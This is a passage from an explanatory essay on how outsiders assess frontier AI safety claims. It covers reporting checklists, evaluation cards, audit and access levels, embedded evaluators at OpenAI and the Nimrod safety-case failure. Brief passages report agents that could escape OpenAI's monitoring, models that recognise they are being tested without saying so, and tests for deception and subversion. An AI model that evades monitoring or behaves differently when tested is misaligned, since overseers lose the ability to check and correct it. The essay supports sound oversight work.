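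The tally used the best grade that any test in any report had earned on each criterion. Of the 23 criteria (STREAM's 28 include some alternatives, such as human or automatic grading), eight were fully met in at least one report, eight were at best partly met, and seven were not met in any report.

That tally makes each report look more complete than it is, because it combines the best parts of all of them. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of the 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the tests in the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19.

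Some of the gaps would have been easy to fill by copying another company's practice. All three companies ran a version of SecureBio's virology test, but Google gave confidence intervals without human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores without labelled intervals. The o3 report also did not explain how its choice of an easier answer format might have affected the result, though SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation.

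Human scores can change what readers conclude from a report. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so its readers learned that the new model was somewhat better than the old ones. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to the chart. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests, and the differences on the other three could have been due to chance. Reed and colleagues disclose a reporting problem in their own chart. The experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did, so the comparison on that test favours the model.

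Reed and colleagues single out three of the seven criteria that no report had met:

- **Example questions.** The Opus 4 report included a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, without showing one. Readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or work out a plan.
- **Full details of elicitation.** The reports gave some basic information about prompts and tools, but too little to judge whether a more tailored effort would have raised the scores.
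- **Falsification conditions.** Anthropic published a threshold for each test but did not say what combination of results would have changed its conclusion. OpenAI had thresholds for internal use.

The companies may have had reasons for these omissions. An example question could reveal dangerous information or end up in the training data of later models. Details of elicitation may help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues answer that a developer can black out the name of a pathogen, that publishing one question does little to spoil a test, and that an independent party can vouch for what the developer withholds. The industry evidently accepts the first point. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, also recommends one example question with hazardous details removed.

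Falsification conditions are harder for developers, who often weigh the evidence as a whole and may have good reason to. A fixed rule can turn out to be wrong once the results are in. Reed and colleagues would therefore accept an indicative list that the developer can depart from. The list would still help a reviewer, who could ask the developer to explain any departure.

These grades describe three reports from 2025, all published before STREAM existed, so the companies could not have been aiming to meet it. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were comparatively detailed for the time, so the grades probably overstate how well the industry as a whole was doing. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and recommended that others grade later releases. Nobody seems to have published STREAM grades for 2026 reports, so it is unclear whether developers have since filled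 the gaps.

### Evaluation reporting beyond biology

Two projects with similar names deal with the reporting of AI tests in general. *EvalCards*, first posted in November 2025, is based on a review of 68 papers. It groups their complaints under reproducibility (whether anyone could repeat the test), accessibility (whether readers can find and understand the results) and accountability (whether anyone can assess the risks and challenge the claims). It proposes a short card for each model that lists the languages and types of input tested and gives every score with its benchmark, metric and prompting method.

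The researchers tried to fill in cards for three models from public documents. For Qwen3-4B, the release announcement listed 119 training languages but did not make clear which ones anyone had tested, and the researchers found no safety tests. OLMo 2 had a single safety score, averaged over six datasets, so a reader could not tell whether the model was weak on toxic language, bias or false statements. Google's announcement of Gemini Flash 2.0 mentioned an internal safety review but gave no concrete findings.

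The project also covers what happens after publication, which STREAM leaves out. Developers should tell readers how to challenge a claim, name the team that will respond, and publish deadlines for a decision. Currently, a reviewer who finds an error in a model report may have nowhere to send it except a public forum.

Developers have to fill in such cards by hand, and experience suggests that many will not. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system that collects results that are already public, matches different names for the same model or benchmark, and shows what is missing. By June 2026, the system covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results.

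The system also breaks down scores that look simpler than they are. For example, someone might claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH", a family of mathematics tests. The card shows that this number is the accuracy on the advanced part of one benchmark, MATH-500, in a collection by the firm Artificial Analysis. Another "MATH" score might come from different questions, in which case the two are not comparable.

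Each card carries four signals:

| Signal | Question | What the public record contained |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Does the record include the basic settings needed to run the test again? | 96.5% of results lacked at least one |
| Completeness | How much of a 28-field description of the benchmark is available? | The median was 10.7%, equivalent to three fields |
| Provenance | Who reported the result, and what known risks does the benchmark carry? | Only one party had reported 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs |
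| Comparability | Do set-ups and scores agree between reports? | In 94 of 181 groups with results from several organisations, scores differed by more than 5% |

The settings most often missing were the limit on output length and the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. For tests of AI agents, no record contained the evaluation plan or the limits on the agent's resources. In the 180 pairs where developers and outsiders had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

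Some of these figures make reporting look worse than it is. The benchmark descriptions come largely from another automated tool, which had matching entries for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark had no entry, so its score of three fields may reflect the tool's limited coverage as much as gaps in the documentation. The settings may also be in an appendix or code repository that the system did not read, but a reviewer would still have to search for them because they are not attached to the score.

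The comparability figure needs care too. Among all pairs with more than one reporting party, only 7.2% differed by more than 5%. The figure of 94 in 181 comes from the narrower group in which several organisations had reported the same metric. The threshold also doesn't account for chance, which could produce a gap of that size on a short test. The provenance finding is harder to dismiss, because when only one party has reported a result, there is no other result to compare it with. Safety benchmarks do better than most in one respect, since the developer was the only source for just 0.8% of them, compared with 15.1% of agent benchmarks.

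Ghosh and colleagues give no grades or pass marks. They want to make omissions visible and let readers decide which matter. The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the project, lets anyone who finds a wrong or missing number on its website report it with a source. This approach can cover thousands of models, which three people grading reports by hand could not, but it finds only simple, structured facts. It can detect a missing temperature setting, for example, but it could not judge whether an account of elicitation is detailed enough, as a STREAM grader does.

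### What the government institutes recommend

Governments have so far offered advice to evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul, that overlaps with STREAM on many points. Under this guidance, evaluators should record the model version, the company hosting it and the inference settings. They should also say whether safeguards were on and why, describe any attempt to bypass them, and report the uncertainty in their results.

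The Network goes further than STREAM on how testers arrive at their final method. Testers usually try many prompts and settings before the run they report. If they do this on the same questions they use for that run, the method may suit those questions and little else. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests dividing the questions into three separate sets, with two to five questions for early exploration, 70–80% for tuning the method, and the remaining 20–30% for the final result. Evaluators should record every change they tried, including those they dropped, with the reason and the effect. A reviewer can then see whether the evaluators stopped improving the method as soon as the score looked convenient.

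The split works poorly for small tests. A set of 33 questions like Anthropic's would leave seven to ten for the final result, too few to show much. The Network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions matters more. For a small private test, it may be better to tune the method on similar questions from elsewhere.

The Network also tells evaluators to report any sign in the model's output that it recognised the test, and to discuss how this might affect the result. STREAM has no criterion for this. Finding no such sign does not rule out recognition, because a model may notice that it is being tested without saying so.

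The guidance is narrower than STREAM in other ways. It addresses outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, and leaves out the interpretation of results, attacks on safeguards, studies of human uplift and most issues specific to agents. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network will turn to agents next. For now, its advice is least developed for agents, whose records were the least complete in the survey by Ghosh and colleagues.

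AISI also describes a post by the French institute that advises evaluators short of time and money to first work out which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. This is close to STREAM's falsification criterion, but evaluators apply it before the test, when they can still avoid running a useless one.

### Full marks for a poor test

An obvious objection to these checklists is that a developer can fill one out completely for a poor test. Suppose a developer gives its model 20 multiple-choice questions, uses one plain prompt and no tools, counts every refusal as a wrong answer, and reports all of this accurately. The report could score well even though the test provides almost no evidence that the model is safe.

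McCaslin and colleagues accept this. STREAM grades the reporting, not the test, and they write that a report can comply even if its tests or its conclusions about risk are "highly flawed", as long as reviewers have enough information to discover the flaws. They warn against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe. Their reply is good but incomplete. If the developer in the example had published only a score of 30%, a reader might have found it reassuring. With the full description, any competent reviewer would dismiss it.

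However, the reply depends on a competent reviewer reading the entries. Many people will see only the total, and a chart full of satisfied criteria looks like approval. Some criteria also give the full point to a developer that briefly explains why it skipped the work, such as comparing its AI grader with human experts or trying other test conditions. A specialist can use the explanation to judge how much to discount the result, but the developer gets the same grade as one that did the work.

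Other criteria apply only "where applicable". For example, a developer that has changed the scoring of a published test should say so. If the developer does not disclose the change, a grader often cannot tell that it was made. McCaslin and colleagues concede that such omissions may not affect the grade.

STREAM's scope is a more practical limitation, because it offers only preliminary advice on uplift studies. Models are reaching the top of many biology benchmarks, and developers increasingly rely on these studies, which can come closer to measuring the real risk. They are often randomised trials with human participants, as in medicine, so STREAM refers researchers to CONSORT itself. But CONSORT does not cover some questions specific to AI and weapons. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so they may substitute a harmless one, and a reader needs to know how far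 success with it predicts success with the real thing. They also cannot recruit terrorists, so they have to choose other participants and justify the choice.

The case for a checklist is still strong, because filling one in takes little work compared with running the tests. McCaslin and colleagues wrote their own sample entries and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. A developer that has run a careful test already knows which model it used, which safeguards were on and how many times it ran the questions. If it cannot answer, that is also useful for a reviewer to know, but the reviewer cannot tell from the form whether the answers given are true.

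## The case for access: reviewers should check as well as read

A completed checklist or safety case cannot show that its evidence is true, and that evidence usually comes from the company that wants to release the model. Advocates of access conclude that outside reviewers have to use the model, read the records and question the staff themselves.

Investors already rely on financial auditors, who examine a company's confidential accounts and publish an opinion for people who will never see them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a similar arrangement for the companies that build the most capable AI models. They doubt that publishing more would be enough, because many of the relevant details are confidential for good reasons and take an expert to interpret. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute for AI auditing, and several of his co-authors belong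 to organisations that might do the audits, so they have a stake in the proposal.

A reviewer who sees only what the developer selects may judge that evidence correctly and still be wrong about the company, because everything in the model report could be true while risks elsewhere go unreported. For example, a developer may control its public product well while its staff use an internal version with wider permissions. It may loosen a filter or add a tool after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm inside a system that links many steps. The company may also store the model's weights insecurely even if it guards its public service carefully.

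### What each assurance level leaves on trust

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor sees more, stays longer and relies less on the company's word.

| Level | Access | A conclusion the auditor might draw | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks or months with one system, including versions with safety filters off, plus written statements from the company | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | The company's account of its training, its practices and its other systems |
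| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several months, with a partial view of the model's internals, samples of logs, unredacted safety cases and staff interviews | The company's test results are repeatable, and it followed its release procedure for this model | That the samples are typical and the company is not deceiving anyone |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years, with every model, record and relevant employee open to examination | The company has done no secret training run above an agreed size | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
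| AAL-4 (very high) | Permanent monitoring, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company has kept to agreed limits on training, even if it tried to cheat | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or a hidden flaw in trusted cryptography |

An AAL-1 audit can catch a model that writes working attack code in standard tests, or a safeguard that plainly fails. It will miss an ability that appears only with skilled elicitation, and it cannot show whether staff follow the policies the auditors are given.

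At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on first-hand evidence. By repeating a sample of the company's tests, the auditor can expose a developer that reported only its favourable runs. Interviews may show that staff routinely skip a step in the written procedure. The auditor also statistically compares the tested model's outputs with those of the public product to confirm that customers get the same model. These checks can reveal carelessness, but they would probably miss an entire system that the company had hidden.

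The two highest levels are meant for that possibility. Their methods include compute accounting, which tracks what a company's chips have been doing. Suppose the chips could have done 100 units of work in a month and the records account for 70. The other 30 may be idle time, bad bookkeeping or an undisclosed training run. At AAL-4, auditors would also test the monitoring equipment for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues draw this level from arms control and think it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

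In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable, and some evaluations had already reached it. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors agreed on methods and on how to protect trade secrets. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Even if every company had followed this advice, reviewers would still have had to assume that the companies were not lying.

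### How thin access hides dangerous abilities

An AAL describes how far people can trust a conclusion about a company. Evaluators who test a single model for dangerous capabilities need a different scale, one that describes what the developer lets them see and do. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, but it doesn't specify what any of them involves.

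Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels that they believe match those phrases:

- AL1 ("best practice"): the evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes with its reasoning, but gets little other information. This is black-box access.
- AL2 ("the state of the art"): the evaluator can also see some of the model's internal workings and gets substantial information about how the developer trained and tested it. This is grey-box access.
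- AL3 ("more innovative"): the evaluator has full access to the model's internals, can retrain it, and gets comprehensive information. This is white-box access.

Charnock and colleagues match the access levels to the Code's standards based on their own interpretation. Oddly, under this match, a developer that offers the lowest level of access would still meet one of the standards. The researchers suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for the largest jumps or when the decision to release depends on the evaluation.

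Evaluators with limited access are more likely to miss a dangerous capability that the model has (a false negative). The simplest cause is a cap on the number of attempts. Suppose a model produces working attack code once in every 500 tries on average. An evaluator whose account allows 100 tries has an 82% chance of seeing no success, and would need about 1,500 tries to reduce that chance to 5%. These figures are invented and assume independent tries. An attacker who can tell when the code works may keep trying.

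Grey-box access can reduce the problem by letting evaluators see the probability a model assigns to each possible next word. They can then calculate how likely a particular answer is, even if the model never gave it during the test. The calculation covers only one wording, so the total chance of a correct answer may be higher.

Refusals are another cause, since they can look like a lack of ability. Developers can rule them out without revealing any internals by giving reviewers a version that does not refuse and switching off the filters around it. Access to the model's written reasoning also helps, since it may show that the model knew the answer. Retraining the model can reveal abilities that ordinary questions do not, which matters if attackers could retrain it too.

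Time limits add to these problems. Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators in a hurry use the tests they already have and cannot follow up on strange results. They can also overstate a danger because they have no time to repeat a test that went wrong. Charnock and colleagues therefore think deeper access would also help developers make better decisions about release.

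### What access costs the developer

Each higher level of access gives the evaluator something worth stealing. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists seven security risks. An outsider might steal the model, reconstruct its capabilities, tamper with it or learn to bypass its safeguards. Someone might also expose material by accident, steal an evaluator's login, or keep access after the evaluation ends. Google supported the work, which drew on 39 experts, including some from AI companies.

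Some of these risks come from the same features that make a test better. The word probabilities that help evaluators find rare answers can also reveal a model's size and structure. A version of the model that never refuses would be useful to anyone planning a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may also carry knowledge from one to another without meaning to.

Other industries manage comparable risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and rooms where visitors can read documents but not copy them. A developer can also let evaluators analyse a model's internals through a controlled interface without giving them the weights. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip, could let evaluators test a model without seeing the model itself or showing the developer their tests. Anthropic and AISI have tried this, but Brundage and colleagues note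 that the trials used only small systems that were not in commercial use.

The financial cost is easier to estimate, though Brundage and colleagues call their figures very uncertain. They put an AAL-1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 at $1 million or more, and the higher levels at several million dollars a year. The largest developers could afford that. Staff time may be harder to find, because the engineers who know how to set up secure access are often busy preparing the same release.

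These concerns justify some restrictions better than others. Keeping records on a locked laptop that stays in the building protects the developer's secrets, and the evaluator can still read everything on it. If the developer also chooses which records go on the laptop, that choice can change what the evaluator finds. The developer may have good reasons for both restrictions, but only choosing the records weakens the evaluator's conclusion, and the evaluator should disclose it.

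### Repeating a test, replacing it and checking the rules

How much access a reviewer needs depends on what they want to check. In a 2025 report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum separates "confirmation", which checks the developer's own work, from "robustness", which tests the same claim by another method. Compliance reviews check whether the company followed its own safety rules.

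Suppose a developer's safety framework requires extra safeguards for any model that solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks. The developer reports a score of 12% for one model and releases it without those safeguards.

A reviewer could repeat the test with the same tasks, prompts and scoring. A result near 12% would suggest the developer reported the score correctly, while 25% would point to a mistake in one of the two runs. The reviewer needs an almost identical version of the model and full instructions, which the Forum says are often difficult to obtain. A matching score would not make the test valid, so the reviewer must also check whether the tasks measure skill at attacking real systems or only at solving puzzles. A reviewer can also examine the reasoning that leads from the results to the decision, as METR has done with Anthropic's reports. But safeguards may work differently in practice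 from how the documents describe them.

A reviewer who uses another method might write new hacking tasks or attack the safeguards directly. If the model solves 30% of the new tasks, the developer's 12% may still be correct for the old ones, but the decision to release looks much weaker. If the model does badly on both sets of tasks, the reviewer can be more confident in the result than after repeating the developer's test, because two different tests are less likely to have the same flaw. The reviewer's own test may also be poor, and few people are both skilled at eliciting capabilities and knowledgeable about the relevant field.

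*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes that an independent party assess whether a company is keeping to its framework. The most useful evidence for such a review might be dates, approvals and minutes. In the example, the reviewer might discover that managers approved the release before the results arrived, or raised the threshold from 10% to 20% the week after. The reviewer might not need access to the model. However, a company can comply perfectly with a bad framework. If a model that solves 12% of the tasks is already dangerous, a compliance review will not reveal it. Homewood and colleagues also warn that the reviews could damage a company's reputation, cost money and create security risks.

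The Forum, a developers' body, says outsiders can also lend a developer expertise it lacks. A virologist who helps design a test can improve the evidence, but someone else should then judge it. The Forum treats outside assessment as a complement to internal work, for use "in appropriate contexts" and with only the minimum information necessary. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to widen their own scope when they find a problem. The two positions conflict most when a reviewer suspects a problem nobody anticipated, because nobody could have known to include the relevant records in the minimum.

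### What readers can infer about withheld material

Even reviewers with full access cannot publish all that they see. A question about making a pathogen more infectious may itself be dangerous, and publishing a jailbreak (a way to get around a model's safeguards) gives readers instructions for misusing the model.

The Frontier Model Forum sorts information about biological tests into three tiers. The public gets the research question, a general account of the method, the main findings and the limitations. Trusted networks, such as government agencies and selected researchers, also get the detailed methods and the full threat model. The most sensitive material, including specific weaknesses of a model and private test questions, goes only to those responsible for dealing with the risk. They may share a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

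Elicitation methods fall in the middle tier, although many of the experts consulted wanted them public. A developer might publish how many hours it spent on elicitation and withhold the techniques. Readers could then judge the amount of effort but not its quality, which is a serious gap in an inability argument.

For several items, the tier depends on the result. For instance, a developer would normally name the model it tested, but might not if the test had found a weakness that attackers could exploit. This is sensible, but it means that readers, including attackers, can infer something about the result from an omission. Suppose, again with invented figures, that developers withhold details after nine in ten alarming results and three in ten harmless ones. A reader who thought there was a 10% chance of an alarming result should raise that to 25% on finding the details missing.

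The Forum also reports that some experts think developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a capability. If the claim is true, the details are less likely to help an attacker. A developer that says its model is harmless but withholds the evidence as too dangerous should therefore have to explain why. It may have a good reason, since test questions can be hazardous even if the model gets them wrong.

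Canada's AI safety institute gives evaluators similar advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the ministry ISED. The institute says evaluators should be as open as they safely can and replace what they withhold with something less sensitive. Instead of publishing dangerous questions, they can describe how they wrote and checked them, and give invented examples. A reader can then judge whether the method was sensible, but not whether the evaluators carried it out well.

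The institute also recommends withholding part of a test so that developers cannot train on it. Readers can then check whether a model was trained on the published part. If it scores 85% on the published questions and 60% on equally hard private ones, it was probably trained on the published ones or something close to them. SecureBio keeps a private set of tasks for this purpose and gives developers only summary scores on its tests, so that they cannot work out which tasks to train on.

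STREAM handles withheld material through attestation, in which an independent party states that it has seen the material and describes what it shows. How much readers learn depends on the wording. For Anthropic's 33 private questions on biological weapons, "we have seen the questions" would establish only that they exist, while "we have seen all 33, and most require the model to work out a plan" would settle the doubt Reed and colleagues raised. Readers would still have to trust that the attesting party was competent and independent, and that the developer had shown it the complete set. Letting the attesting party choose which files to inspect would help confirm that the set was complete.

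### AEF-1 and the four days with Astra

The reliability of an attestation or an outside test also depends on the conditions in which the evaluators worked. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a standard for these conditions, AEF-1. Evaluators who adopt it disclose what access they had, how long they had it, who paid them and what conflicts of interest they have.

SecureBio, which helped write the standard, explains how it applies the standard. It asks for versions of a model with and without safeguards, and says publicly if its access was inadequate. It accepts money for some assessments but never makes payment depend on the result. Developers can read its reports before publication and ask it to remove confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

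NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes SecureBio's disclosure for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had agreed to five business days of testing before the public release. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the five days, but then received only four business days, or six calendar days.

If SecureBio had found no dangerous ability, the disclosure that it had only four days would have given readers reason to ask what it might have found in the other 16 days. The short time would not have been a reason to doubt a dangerous ability that it did find. Without the disclosure, readers would have had no reason to treat the assessment differently from one that lasted a month.

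Other evaluators told NPR that short deadlines are common. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, said they often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power, because evaluators who refuse the terms may get no access. AEF-1 can make bad terms visible but cannot improve them, so Kokotajlo wants the law to require evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

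Evaluators may also have reasons other than fees to stay on good terms with developers. METR says the only payment it takes from AI companies is access to their products without being charged for all the computing power it uses. It admits that this arrangement, and its need to work with unreleased models, give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

### Evaluators inside the companies

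In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. An evaluator with that access could follow a suspicion from a test result to the code and then to the engineer who wrote it. This would help when a suspicion arises unexpectedly, provided that the evaluator can in fact look wherever an employee can.

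Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. NPR reported that Accenture already worked with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. A critical safety finding could hurt Accenture's sales. The companies' press releases did not mention the possible conflict, and Anthropic did not reply to NPR's questions. Readers cannot rule out that Accenture's evaluators will go easy on Anthropic, though none of this shows that they will. A firm without that business would not raise this doubt. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose such relationships, and would require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3.

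OpenAI had already tried a version of the idea. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site and kept the laptops it issued them on the premises.

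METR and Redwood found several flaws that agents could have used to escape monitoring or security limits. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The exercise is good evidence for the access view, since a reader of OpenAI's documents could hardly have found flaws that OpenAI did not know about. The public learned much less than OpenAI, which received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood published a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. They had agreed not to disclose those redactions independently, so readers cannot tell what is missing.

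Access can also produce more material than anyone can read. METR and a Redwood researcher spent six days in total at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, OpenAI said on 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information, and some of the violations involved work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

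Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and he believed he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups. He took this to imply that he had leaked trade secrets, which he denied. In their open letter, the three fired researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

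In a 9 October statement, published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI said an investigation had found a breach beyond what the letter described. The company denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It also said it was completing contracts with outside assessors. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no further details about what the three had done.

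Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI may have enforced a reasonable rule about confidential information, and it may be unable to give details without revealing more of that information or discussing private employment matters. But employees who do not know what they are allowed to share will probably tell evaluators less, whatever the reason for the dismissals. A written rule on what staff may tell a named evaluator would protect both the employees and the company's secrets.

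### OpenAI's November agreements

The contracts that OpenAI had promised were the four agreements of 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can receive some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. The tasks and terms vary:

- Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months on the claims about subversion. OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to, and can withhold material on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.
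- METR will assess alignment (whether models do what people intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed in October, when it asked for roughly the access of an employee studying the same questions.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and the exploiting of faulty tasks.
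- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so much of its work will improve the developer's evidence rather than judge it.

Critics said these terms fell short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI controls much of what the assessors examine and approves many of the people who examine it. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but agreed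 that the programme fell short. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The rules for talking to staff show why the details of access matter. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This may well deter an employee with a complaint about the company. Assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and can ask OpenAI for a formal statement about something they have learned informally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls this process "attestation", but the statement comes from the company under review, so it lacks the independence on which STREAM's attestations depend.

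Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated 13 November, says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. From early December, its staff will be able to use a few models, see their unedited reasoning, and read transcripts of earlier tests and safety case documents. On the scale of Brundage and colleagues, some of this material belongs to AAL-2, but the six-week duration is closer to AAL-1. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends.

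OpenAI can refuse requests for more access and ask for redactions. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. The summer evaluators could not give a similar account of their redactions. Transluce will also document its working conditions under AEF-1. The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the public will have to trust the committee to act on any problem in a model that nobody outside the company can otherwise test.

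## The case for doubt: what documents and tests cannot show

Even an assessor who could read every log and question anyone at the company would be judging a model from documents and test results, and sceptics doubt that these can ever show a powerful AI system to be safe. Some of the doubt comes from inside safety engineering. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, warn in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) that people may assess the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for the risks they do assess, or fail to tell the public clearly what they are claiming.

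### Arguing towards a known conclusion

Whoever writes a safety case knows the conclusion before starting work. Nancy Leveson of MIT, probably the best-known critic of safety cases, examined the method in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She thinks that starting from the conclusion invites confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports a belief and overlooking evidence against it.

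A safety case can be biased even if its author is honest. Suppose a team spends a year building a model and then sees it complete one hacking task out of 60. They may reasonably suspect that the answer leaked into the test and check, but they are less likely to check the 59 failures as carefully for signs that the testers gave up too early. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

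The standard example is a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, number XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, which the aircraft's manufacturers had completed by 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister who later became a judge, investigated the loss and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* compares the safety case with the aircraft:

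| Statement in the safety case | The aircraft itself |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment where the fire began | The compartment had neither |
| The hot-air duct that ignited the fuel was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight, for air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some of it was in poor condition, and some ducting had none |
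| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

Anyone who flew or repaired Nimrods could have corrected some of these statements, but very few people at the aircraft's home base knew the safety case existed. The manufacturers left 40% of the hazards open. Everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, so they thought they were only writing down what they already knew.

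The false statement about fire suppression was worse than an omission because it gave later readers a reason to stop worrying about fire. The fire may also have started without any part of the aircraft failing. Fuel probably overflowed through a valve during refuelling, ran back along the fuselage, seeped in and reached the duct. Tests of the valve and the duct would have shown both working as designed.

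The Nimrod review was less hostile to safety cases than critics sometimes make it sound. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* reports that the review named their use as a major contributor to the accident. Looking back in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), the judge listed the safety case as one of seven factors, along with a poor 1960s design, an ageing fleet and budget cuts. He said that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" by lulling people into false security, but he also called them invaluable when used properly. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), he concluded that a carefully prepared safety case would have saved XV230.

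Nimrod shows that a safety case can mislead, and also that the aircraft needed a good one. Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to write their own safety cases and call them "Risk Cases", so that the writers would ask how they might lose the aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority, which the ministry created after his review, still calls them safety cases.

### Can a critic cure the bias?

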